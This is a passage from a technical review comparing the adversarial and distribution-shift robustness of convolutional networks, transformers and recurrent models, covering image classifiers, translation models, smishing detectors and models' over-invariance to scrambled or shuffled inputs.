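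ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were both trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training that perturbs each image in a single step. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack, because perturbations on top of its heavy augmentation made the images too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. Against AutoAttack, DeiT-S then scored 35.5% and ResNet-50 26.4%.

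To find the source of the nine-point difference, Bai and colleagues gave ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's set-up. Training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) that transformers normally use, and became unstable with heavy augmentation. Changing the activation function, which a network applies to each number between its layers, brought the scores almost level. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a corner at zero. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Adversarial training relies on gradients, which change abruptly at ReLU's corner. With GELU, ResNet-50 scored 35.51% and DeiT-S 35.50%, a difference of five images in 50,000.

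The two models' recipes still differed, because ResNet-50 kept its usual optimiser and light augmentation. When DeiT-S was trained with those too, its accuracy against a 100-step attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about eight points below ResNet-50 with GELU. So the models tie when each uses the recipe that suits it, but ResNet-50 leads when both use the convolutional recipe. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also trained its transformers with a separate recipe, because the convolutional one lowered their accuracy.

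Bai and colleagues also tried a texture patch attack, which pastes four patches onto an image, covering at most 10% of it, and optimises their patterns to mislead the model. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%. The researchers suspected that the gap came from CutMix, an augmentation used to train DeiT-S but not ResNet-50. CutMix pastes a piece of one training image onto another, much as the attack pastes patches. Adding it to ResNet-50's training raised accuracy to 49.1%, and combining it with random distortions raised accuracy to 52.4%.

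That last figure is the best of eight combinations of augmentations, and DeiT-S had no such search. With the same three augmentations as DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, less than one percentage point above DeiT-S. It is fairer to call this a tie, and augmentation accounts for all of the original 28-point gap.

### Is an activation function part of the architecture?

Because Bai and colleagues count the GELU activation function as part of the transformer's training recipe, they conclude that convolutional networks trained with that recipe are as robust as transformers. But an activation function takes part in every prediction, whereas augmentation and the optimiser only affect the weights the model learns. If architecture means the structure of a model's computation, ResNet-50 with ReLU and ResNet-50 with GELU are different architectures, and their robust accuracy differs by nine points.

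On either definition, a convolutional network without self-attention was as robust as a transformer. But the experiment did not include DeiT-S with ReLU. If that model also lost nine points, the activation function would have the same effect in both architectures. If it lost very little, self-attention would be preventing most of the harm from ReLU, and transformers would be more robust than convolutional networks whenever both used ReLU.

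The benefit of a smooth activation also depends on the training recipe. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported on more than 1,200 adversarially trained ResNet-type networks. GELU, SiLU and a third smooth function were in most cases no better than ReLU under a basic form of adversarial training, but they were better under a more advanced form, especially SiLU. Smooth functions also worked well only when the researchers exempted certain parameters of the normalisation layers from weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The nine points therefore can't be attributed entirely to either architecture or training.

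In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested how robustness varies with the activation function's largest second derivative, a measure of how sharply the function bends. They trained networks with functions from an adjustable family and attacked them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was highest when the value lay between 4 and 10, for two sizes of residual network, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training. GELU's value is about 0.8 and SiLU's is 0.5, both below this range, while ReLU's is infinite because of its corner. Giving two architectures the same GELU may therefore make both less robust than they could be with another activation function. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, and both of their networks were convolutional, so the best range for a transformer could be different.

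Other design choices matter as much. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' smallest redesigned network, with 19 million parameters, scored 54.4% against AutoAttack, while a standard wide residual network with 267 million scored 52.8%. Much of the gain came from rearranging the layers within each block and making the network deeper and narrower. Some changes affected ordinary and robust accuracy differently. Squeeze-and-excitation, a component that strengthens some of a layer's outputs and weakens others, usually helps ordinary accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy by about half a point until the researchers added a connection that bypassed it. All of these networks are convolutional, so knowing that a network is convolutional isn't enough to predict its robust accuracy.

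### Replacing self-attention with convolution

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) came closest to directly swapping self-attention for convolution under adversarial training. They compared three models that are similar in size and need similar amounts of computation. ViT-S is a standard vision transformer. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps in stages, like a ResNet. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a ViT, with the same patches and a stack of identical blocks, but uses convolution in place of self-attention.

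Singh and colleagues also varied the stem, the first part of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each in one step, while a convolutional stem applies a few small, overlapping convolutions. They trained every model against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images under that limit and under ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits not used in training. The basic recipe was 50 epochs from random weights with light augmentation. The full recipe started from a model already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet images, and added heavy augmentation and 250 more epochs. Each cell gives robust accuracy in percent against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, in that order.

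| | Patch stem, basic recipe | Patch stem, full recipe | Convolutional stem, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 / 28.9 / 8.8 | 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 44.2 / 36.6 / 14.9 | 45.9 / 49.2 / 27.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 / 35.5 / 15.1 | 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 | 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating self-attention. With the full recipe, the two models are within a point of each other on all three attacks when they use a patch stem. With a convolutional stem, they are within about two points, and neither leads on all three. With the basic recipe, the models tie against ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-S leads by almost 15 points against ℓ2 and 11 against ℓ1. The full recipe removes nearly all of that advantage, so the basic recipe's results are not enough to conclude that self-attention makes robustness generalise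 better.

The full recipe added 11 to 13 points of ℓ∞ robustness to each model with a patch stem. Under that recipe, the two convolutional models differ by 4.4 points, far more than Isotropic ConvNeXt-S differs from ViT-S, so the overall layout mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. The stem had little effect on ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ robustness but a large effect on its robustness to the other attacks. Under the basic recipe, where only the stem differed, a convolutional stem raised its ℓ2 robustness from 28.9% to 40.2%.

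The table also contains the best evidence so far of an interaction between architecture and perturbation. In every column, ConvNeXt-T performs better relative to ViT-S against ℓ∞ attacks than against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. With the basic recipe, it leads by 5.3 points on ℓ∞ and trails by 6.6 on ℓ2. With a convolutional stem and the full recipe, it leads by 1.4 and trails by 2.0. These last gaps are small given that testing on 5,000 images gives each figure a standard error of about 0.7 points, and chance differences between training runs would add to that. Singh and colleagues report the same pattern across several model sizes, with ConvNeXt best on the attack it trained against and ViT best on the others. This makes chance a less likely explanation, though they didn't test the interaction statistically.

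### Natural distribution shifts

In one respect, Bai and colleagues did find transformers more robust. Natural distribution shifts are differences between training and test images that no attacker has chosen, such as fog or an unusual artistic style. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs, DeiT-S scored 13.0% and ResNet-50 scored 8.3%. The best recipe they found for ResNet-50 raised it only to 10.8%. DeiT-S also led on corrupted images and on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, where it scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 with the best recipe 6.3%. (ImageNet-A is a harsh test for ResNet-50 in particular, because its creators kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.)

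The transformer's advantage remained after other attempts to remove it. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S, but it gained little of its teacher's robustness. When they reversed the roles, DeiT-S became far more robust than the ResNet-50 it was imitating. DeiT-S was also more robust than ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and about the same ordinary accuracy, although the lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points. They attributed the advantage to the transformer's self-attention-like design.

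The following year, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), a group that included two of the same researchers, disagreed in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* They trained every model with the standard 300-epoch recipe for DeiT and about the same amount of computation. This was a strict match and, if anything, favoured the transformer, since the recipe was designed for it. They then copied parts of the transformer's design, except self-attention, into convolutional networks. Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels raised one network's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, already above DeiT-S at 16.2%. Larger filters also helped, as did removing some of the activation and normalisation layers, provided the right ones remained. In one design, keeping only the first activation layer in each block improved every score, while keeping only the second lowered ordinary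 accuracy by almost ten points.

With all three changes, a purely convolutional network beat DeiT-S on four kinds of natural shift, by margins from 0.5 points on corrupted images to 4.0 on artistic renditions. Bai and colleagues were right that the architecture explained the gap, but the gap did not depend on self-attention.

The patch stem seems to have opposite effects on adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts. Wang and colleagues found that cutting the image into large separate patches helped with natural shifts, while Singh and colleagues gained adversarial robustness by removing separate patches. This evidence is only tentative, because the two studies used different networks and Wang and colleagues did no adversarial training. Testing a single set of networks for both kinds of robustness could show whether the same component raises one and lowers the other.

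Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, questioned whether training recipes should be matched at all. To match recipes, Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its regularisation, which weakened the transformer. Pinto and colleagues also distrusted matching by parameter count, since two versions of the same large ViT each have about 305 million parameters, but one needs four times as much computation. They instead compared strong published models, each trained with its own recipe, and found no clear winner between convolutional networks and transformers on natural distribution shifts and related tests.

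They also tested for a shared weakness by joining a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuning 13 models on these pairs. For 12 of the models, accuracy stayed above 99% when the photograph was replaced with a random one, but fell to chance when the digit was replaced. The thirteenth, a large ViT, behaved almost the same way. Both families had learned to use the digit, which was the easier cue, and ignore the photograph. This result gives some support to the idea that their failures have a common cause, although random replacements are much weaker than adversarial attacks.

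Comparing models that each use their best training recipe helps someone choose one to deploy, but it is less useful for explaining why a model is robust, because any advantage could come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

### Architecture and the training objective

The effect of architecture can also reverse depending on what the model is trained to do. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy attacked models that had learned from images without labels. MoCoV3 trains a model to match two altered copies of an image and distinguish them from other images. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a slowly changing teacher. The figures below are the share of ordinary ImageNet accuracy that each model lost, averaged over a range of attacks.

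| Training method | ResNet-50 | ViT of similar size | ViT-B, about four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 61% | 51% |
| DINO | 55% | not given | 42% |

Moving from a ResNet to a transformer made MoCoV3 less robust and DINO more robust. Size alone can't explain the reversal, because ViT-B was larger than the ResNet by the same amount under both methods. But Çağatan and colleagues used weights that other groups had published, so the number of epochs and the augmentation also varied. They also averaged results over attacks, which is a much weaker test than worst-case robust accuracy. None of these models had adversarial training, and a strong attack at the usual perturbation limit would probably have reduced their accuracy to near zero, as it did for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

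Pre-training can change which model is more robust even when the architecture stays the same. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared two ViTs of identical design and size, one trained with DINO's successor and the other with CLIP, which learns from captioned images. The DINO-style model was steadier under JPEG compression, fog and changes in brightness, and the CLIP model was steadier under several other changes. These are ordinary alterations rather than attacks, but the result shows how easily a difference in pre-training could be mistaken for a difference in architecture.

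### Matched comparisons from 2026

Recent adversarially trained models are much more robust than those of 2021, and the gap between convolutional networks and transformers has stayed small. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and reduces the resolution of its feature maps in stages. Both models have just under 200 million parameters and were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, strong augmentation and the same three-step attack, which makes them one of the best-matched pairs available. The paper also includes a ResNet-101, but notes that it had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, so its result isn't directly comparable.

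Training recipe made a larger difference than architecture among three models reported in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026). Swin-B, a transformer, scored 38.3% with one group's recipe and 56.2% with another's, a difference of about 18 points. ConvNeXt-B from the second group scored 54.5%, less than two points below that group's Swin-B.

Swin is more robust than ConvNeXt in both of these pairs, whereas ConvNeXt was more robust than ViT against the same kind of attack in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. These results are consistent because Swin's staged layout is closer to ConvNeXt's than to ViT's, although Swin and ViT are both transformers. They are another reason to doubt that "transformer" and "convolutional network" are the right categories. Neither 2026 comparison includes a visual state space model, and each pair was tested only against ℓ∞ attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*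 (2025) extends the comparison to 40 pre-trained backbones.

Recent papers only partly reflect the results of matched comparisons. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, accepts that the early comparisons were unfair, but goes too far in saying that convolutional networks can outperform transformers against strong gradient-based attacks in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. In those experiments, the two architectures tied on such attacks, and the convolutional network did better only on texture patches. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) again ranks vision transformers above convolutional networks, based on models that were trained differently. Work on adversarial training for transformers has mostly aimed at improving them. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples. A 2022 study by Mo and colleagues found no automatic advantage for transformers and proposed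 better ways to train them, and a 2024 method by Dingeto and Kim used extra regularisation to put transformers ahead of convolutional networks.

### Translation models

Matched comparisons are rarer for text. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Michel and colleagues attacked two translation models, a transformer and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences. Both were trained on the same translated sentences with the same optimiser and regularisation. Neither had large-scale pretraining, the advantage of BERT that complicated the TextFooler results. The match was still loose, because the transformer had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, while the LSTM had two in each. The LSTM also used attention over the source sentence, so the comparison is between recurrence and self-attention,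 not between models with and without attention.

The attacker used the model's gradients to choose three words in each sentence, then replaced them either with words chosen from the ten closest to each in the model's numerical representations or with misspellings made by swapping letters inside the word. Michel and colleagues measured the damage as the percentage fall in a score that compares the translation's character sequences with those of a human translation.

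Neighbouring words lowered the LSTM's score by 15.0% to 17.1% and the transformer's by 18.6% to 20.7%. In models that process whole words, misspellings lowered the LSTM's score by 23.6% to 24.9% and the transformer's by 21.6% to 23.2%. The transformer was weaker against neighbouring words and stronger against misspellings in all six comparisons, which covered three source languages (Czech, German and French), each with models that process whole words and models that split them into smaller pieces.

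This interaction is more consistent than any in the image experiments, but the two models were not tested on the same edits. Each model has its own numerical representations of words, so a word's neighbours in the transformer may be worse substitutes than its neighbours in the LSTM. The Czech results suggest this, because the attacked sentences aimed at the transformer scored about three points lower for resemblance to the originals, on the same character-based score, than those aimed at the LSTM. In French, with whole-word models, the resemblance was nearly equal, but the transformer still lost more (18.6% against 15.2%). Unequal edits therefore probably explain only part of the effect.

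Many of the substitutions of neighbouring words also changed the meaning. One turned the French for "Why do this?" into something like "interrogate do this?". The misspellings preserved meaning better, so the finding that the transformer resists them slightly better is more reliable than the result for neighbouring words. Michel and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

### Scam detectors

A larger gap appears in a 2026 study of smishing, which is phishing by text message. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested five detectors on English and Swahili messages. Random Forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees and treat a message as a set of weighted word counts. A third detector combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The other two, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are transformers pre-trained on text in many languages. The attacks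 disguised characters, altered the spacing, or translated key phrases between English and Swahili. The table shows how much of its F1 score each detector lost under the heaviest version of each attack. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most scams and raises few false alarms.)

| | Disguised characters | Altered spacing | Switched language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 95% | 89% | 70% |
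| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

Chiuseni and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but these models differ in almost everything else too. Only the transformers had multilingual pre-training, which is the most obvious reason why translating a phrase barely affected them. The transformers also split words into pieces, so a disguised word can still contain a familiar fragment, while the other detectors treat it as an unknown word. A convolutional network could also have multilingual pre-training and split words into pieces.

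The attacks also differed. The first three detectors faced edits made without any knowledge of the model, while the edits against the transformers targeted the words that received the most attention. Untargeted edits had reduced the transformers' scores by less than 3%, so the targeting probably narrowed the gap. It also means the percentages in the upper and lower halves of the table measure different threats.

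A statistical test gave p = 0.0024 for the difference between the two groups. It treated 15 combinations of model and attack as independent observations, although they came from only five models and one test set with about 71 scam messages. The test also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training, because every transformer was pre-trained and no other model was.

Random Forest and XGBoost are the best-matched pair in the study because they used the same word counts and were tested against the same kinds of attack. They differed by at most four points on disguised characters and altered spacing, but by 45 points when the language switched. Even between two similar models, a small gap under one kind of edit was a poor predictor of the gap under another.

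## Experiments with changes that destroy an input's meaning

In the matched comparisons, a model did well by keeping its answer when the input changed. Keeping the answer is a fault if the change removes what the answer depended on. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) demonstrates this fault in RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa gave a probability of 99% that a sentence about drawing distinctions when reviewing history implies "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past". Gupta and colleagues then sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, which produced "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa still gave a probability of 97% that it followed.

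### Scoring answers to nonsense

A sorted sentence has no correct label, so robust accuracy doesn't apply. Researchers often measure agreement instead, the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer before and after the change. They also record confidence, the average probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. On a task with three possible answers, Gupta and colleagues want both figures to be near 33%, as they would be for a model that guessed at random and gave each answer about the same probability. Both figures are needed because, if the three answers were equally common, a model that answered "unrelated" to every scrambled pair with complete confidence would also have an agreement of 33%.

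Both figures depend on the assumption that the change destroyed the meaning, which only people can confirm. Gupta and colleagues showed crowd workers 900 altered sentences and 900 originals. The majority judged 94% of the shuffled sentences and 8% of the originals incomprehensible. Other workers reconstructed altered sentence pairs as best they could and then labeled them. They got 35% right, compared with 77% for unaltered pairs.

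Most of these experiments use random changes, so they measure average behaviour. An attacker who searched for changes that destroy the input's meaning but leave the model's answer the same would probably find worse cases.

### Rearranged image patches

In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in three ways. Shuffling cuts the image into square blocks and moves them to random positions. Rotation leaves the blocks in place but turns each one by a random multiple of 90 degrees. Infilling covers the centre of the image, where the object usually is, with blocks copied from the edges. Unlike adversarial patches, these changes are not optimised to mislead the model.

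The vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified 84.1% of the unaltered images correctly. When the images were shuffled in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, it still gave 57.8% of them their original label, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Qin and colleagues also report accuracy far above guessing for rotation and infilling, and very confident answers on some images they consider unrecognisable.

ViT-B/16 splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 32-pixel block contains four whole patches, and shuffling the blocks leaves the content of every patch intact. Accuracy fell to 32.9% with 24-pixel blocks, which cut across the patches. Qin and colleagues infer that the model's tolerance of shuffling comes partly from its use of non-overlapping patches. But smaller blocks also break the image into more pieces (256 instead of 144 for an image of 384 by 384 pixels), which could by itself explain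 some of the fall.

Even the lower figure is well above the 9.2% that Qin and colleagues report for a comparable convolutional network. This is the largest difference between architectures in the experiments on meaningless input, and it suggests that the transformer is more over-invariant. However, the low score shows only that the convolutional network stopped giving the original label. The network may have given a wrong label with equal confidence. Convolutional networks also aren't always this sensitive. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about text, cites two earlier studies in which shuffling patches barely reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. The effect of shuffling probably depends a great deal on how many pieces the image is cut into.

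Other researchers have counted the same tolerance as a strength. In a 2021 study cited by Qin and colleagues, Naseer and colleagues found that vision transformers perform well when patches are shuffled or hidden, and suggested that they may be more robust than convolutional networks. For hidden patches this is often reasonable, because a dog half hidden behind a fence is still recognisably a dog. But if someone shuffles the photograph until no person can tell what it showed, "dog" is no longer a justified answer. Between these cases, whether the tolerance is a strength depends on whether people can still recognise the object. Qin and colleagues relied on their own impression of this and did not test viewers, so some of the 57.8% may be images in which the dog was still visible in pieces.

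To find out what the model was using, Qin and colleagues trained another ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images, with the original labels. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, five points below the standard model. On artistic renditions of the same classes, its accuracy was up to 17 points lower than the standard model's, a drop of nearly half. Shuffled images evidently keep patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs but are much less reliable elsewhere. Many of these patterns seem to be textures. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, models trained on rearranged images classified by texture 5 to 31 percentage points more often than the standard model did.

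Qin and colleagues then used rearranged images as negative examples. One version of the training required the model to assign equal probability to every class for a rearranged image, and another required its output for the rearranged image to differ from its output for the original. Both reduced accuracy on rearranged images almost to chance, as intended. Accuracy on other images improved only slightly. In the equal-probability version with rotated blocks, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone improved from 77.6% to 78.2% on ordinary photographs, from 50.8% to 52.4% on corrupted ones and from 20.3% to 21.4% on artistic renditions. The training removed nearly all of the over-invariance to rearranged patches but hardly changed sensitivity to natural shifts, so the two weaknesses are largely separate.

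### Scrambled sentences

Gupta and colleagues applied nine destructive changes to text. Some only reorder the words, by sorting, reversing or shuffling them. Others drop, repeat or replace the half of the words that matter least to the model's answer, according to its gradients. Shuffling left RoBERTa's answer unchanged for 79% of sentence pairs in MNLI, a large dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The figure was 85% for film reviews and 88% for pairs of questions that might be duplicates, where guessing would give 50%. Average confidence was 94.6% on altered MNLI pairs and 98.3% on the originals.

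A recurrent network reads words in sequence, so one might expect it to depend more on their order. Gupta and colleagues tested this with two versions of ESIM, a recurrent model that also uses attention to align the words of the two sentences. The table gives agreement on MNLI in percent, averaged over each group of changes. (Each group includes a change that copies words from one sentence into the other. For this change, the measure is how often the model answers that the second sentence follows.)

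| | Reordered words | Dropped, repeated or replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (transformer) | 80.5 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa (transformer) | 82.4 | 65.6 |
| XLNet (transformer) | 81.3 | 62.1 |
| ESIM with pre-trained language model | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| ESIM without it | 74.2 | 75.3 |

Every model was far above 33% on both groups, so neither recurrence nor self-attention prevents over-invariance. ESIM was slightly better than the transformers at detecting reordered words but clearly worse at detecting missing or replaced ones. The effect of architecture therefore seems to depend on the perturbation, though each model's gradients determined which words were altered, so the models were not tested on the same inputs in the right-hand column.

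Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) compared more architectures in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They trained transformers, two recurrent networks (InferSent and a BiLSTM) and a convolutional network on MNLI, then scrambled both sentences of each test pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original position. Their main result is that RoBERTa correctly labelled at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of pairs. That figure is not informative, because a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

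A better measure is the percentage of scrambled versions that keep the correct label, counting only pairs that the model labelled correctly before scrambling. A model that ignored word order would score 100%, and one that guessed would score 33%. Sinha and colleagues also ran part of the experiment on Chinese sentences, with models trained in Chinese.

| | Ordinary accuracy, English | Correct label kept, English | Correct label kept, Chinese |
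|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (transformer) | 90.6% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| BART-large (transformer) | 90.2% | 68.9% | not given |
| DistilBERT (smaller transformer) | 80.0% | 77.5% | not given |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 65.8% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 66.2% | 80.0% | 70.1% |
| ConvNet (convolutional) | 63.1% | 77.3% | 80.8% |

No architecture was consistently best across the two languages. In English, the older architectures were more over-invariant than the two large transformers. But the smaller transformer scored almost the same as the convolutional network, which suggests that size or pre-training matters more than self-attention. In Chinese, the BiLSTM was slightly less over-invariant than RoBERTa, and the convolutional network moved from the middle of the range to the top, although its ordinary accuracy there was only 40.7%.

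The models may also reach similar scores in different ways. The transformers kept the correct label more often when scrambling happened to put words next to typical neighbours, such as an adjective beside a noun. The recurrent and convolutional networks showed no such tendency, and they were less confident about scrambled sentences than the transformers.

People found scrambled pairs hard to label, but perhaps not as hard as Sinha and colleagues suggest. Two experts labelled 200 of them and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because the researchers had chosen pairs that it labelled correctly. A fairer comparison uses the half of the sample for which RoBERTa had also labelled the unscrambled original correctly. The better expert got 65% of these right, while RoBERTa averaged 70.7% over all scrambled versions of such pairs. Readers can often guess the original sentence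 from a scrambled one, such as "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", so scrambling doesn't always remove the information needed for the task.

To find out which information the models use, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a third transformer, ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for language understanding. They then scrambled one sentence in each example that a model had classified correctly. In film reviews, a single word often determined the model's answer. The review was positive every time the most influential word appeared in a list of positive words, and negative 94% of the time when that word appeared in a list of negative words.

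On tasks with two texts, models relied heavily on matching words between them. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. On a task that asks whether a passage answers a question, Pham and colleagues found 15 heads that linked similar words in the two texts, wherever those words appeared. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on questions the model had previously got right. Switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. Self-attention therefore offers a convenient way to compare words regardless of order, but it can't be the only way, since recurrent and convolutional networks are over-invariant too.

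Pham and colleagues avoided the problem of inputs without a correct answer by swapping two nouns in a question. The swap usually keeps the question grammatical but changes its meaning, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" When the task was to detect duplicate questions, the models kept 86.9% of their previously correct answers. Half of the original pairs were not duplicates, so if nearly every swap changed the meaning, a careful reader would have kept only a little over half of the answers.

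### Teaching models to reject scrambled input

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained classifiers to reject nonsense by adding a scrambled copy of each normal training example, labelled "invalid". Some copies had single words out of place, while others kept runs of two or three words together, which makes the scrambling harder to detect.

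A BERT model trained this way on MNLI flagged 94.5% of pairs whose first sentence had been scrambled in three-word runs, and 99.2% of those scrambled word by word. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal pairs. It also flagged at least 93.9% of scrambled pairs in ANLI, a harder dataset it had not trained on. The training also improved results on some grammatical sentences. One test uses pairs in which the second sentence copies consecutive words from the first but does not follow from it. Ordinary BERT recognised this in only 0.6% of the pairs, and the new model did so in 38.1%.

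Gupta and colleagues had earlier added an "invalid" label with similar success. Their RoBERTa model detected 97.1% of altered MNLI examples, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Treating low-confidence answers as rejections detected only 58%. They also trained models on one kind of change at a time. A model trained on shuffled sentences detected 99.6% of sorted sentences but only 32.9% of those with missing words, while a model trained on missing words detected 94.4% of shuffled sentences. Robustness transferred unevenly between these changes, as it did between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations.

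Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to assign equal probability to all three labels when given scrambled text. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one scrambled version labelled correctly then fell from about 98% to 33%, while accuracy on unscrambled text did not fall. If the retrained model had been guessing separately on each version, that share would have stayed near 100%. Instead, it seems to give nearly all scrambled pairs the same label, though with little confidence.

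Pham and colleagues made models more sensitive to word order without giving them a way to reject inputs. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on a task, they trained it to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs, the share of correct answers that stayed the same after the words were scrambled fell from 80.8% to 64.0%. Accuracy on unscrambled RTE pairs rose by about one point on average, and accuracy on the other benchmark tasks they tried changed by less than 0.3 points.

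These remedies worked without replacing the architecture, which shows that BERT and RoBERTa can detect scrambled sentences but that ordinary fine-tuning does little to train them to do so.

The text experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards; RoBERTa-large, for example, has 355 million parameters. They don't show whether the weakness persists in current large language models, which can reply that a question makes no sense. Checking only whether the answer stays the same after scrambling would be a poor test of these models, because a model that can unscramble a sentence can reasonably give the original answer. A useful test would also record whether the model detected the scrambling.

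### How adversarial training can increase over-invariance

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer, while training on "invalid" examples does the opposite. Tramèr and colleagues use a simple artificial task to explain how adversarial training can go wrong. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, whose sign determines the true label, and a second feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the two signs match in only 50.5% of all possible inputs, but the training data contain mostly typical cases, in which they match 99% of the time.

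An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂. A model trained against this attacker therefore does best by ignoring x₁ and using x₂, which gives it 99% robust accuracy on data like its training set. But when x₁ changes sign, the true label changes and the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature. They suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature in MNIST, because it helps to identify an 8 and is hard for an attacker to change but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

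They tested the effect with digits edited to look like other digits. For each image, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it. They then measured how often each model agreed with people on the edits that had changed people's answers. When the edits changed only a few pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, and five networks designed or trained to resist perturbations agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist perturbations within that limit never did. The second comparison used few images, because at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for only 21 of the 100 edits.

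Networks agreed with people less often as Tramèr and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ limit used in adversarial training from 0 to 0.4. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on edits of 0.3 or more. Protection against ordinary attacks hardly extends beyond the limit used in training, so over-invariance generalised further than the robustness that caused it. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training raised agreement with people, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

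These experiments used digits that had been changed into other digits, so they don't establish that adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to changes that turn an image into nonsense, such as shuffling its patches. Running the tests by Qin and colleagues on adversarially trained vision transformers and convolutional networks would show whether it does.

### Architecture, training data or task

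The best evidence that the task matters comes from Pham and colleagues, who used the same pre-trained transformers for every task. The table shows the share of the models' correct answers that stayed correct when the words of one sentence were shuffled.

| Task | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% |
| Does one text follow from another (RTE)? | 75.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% |
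| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% |

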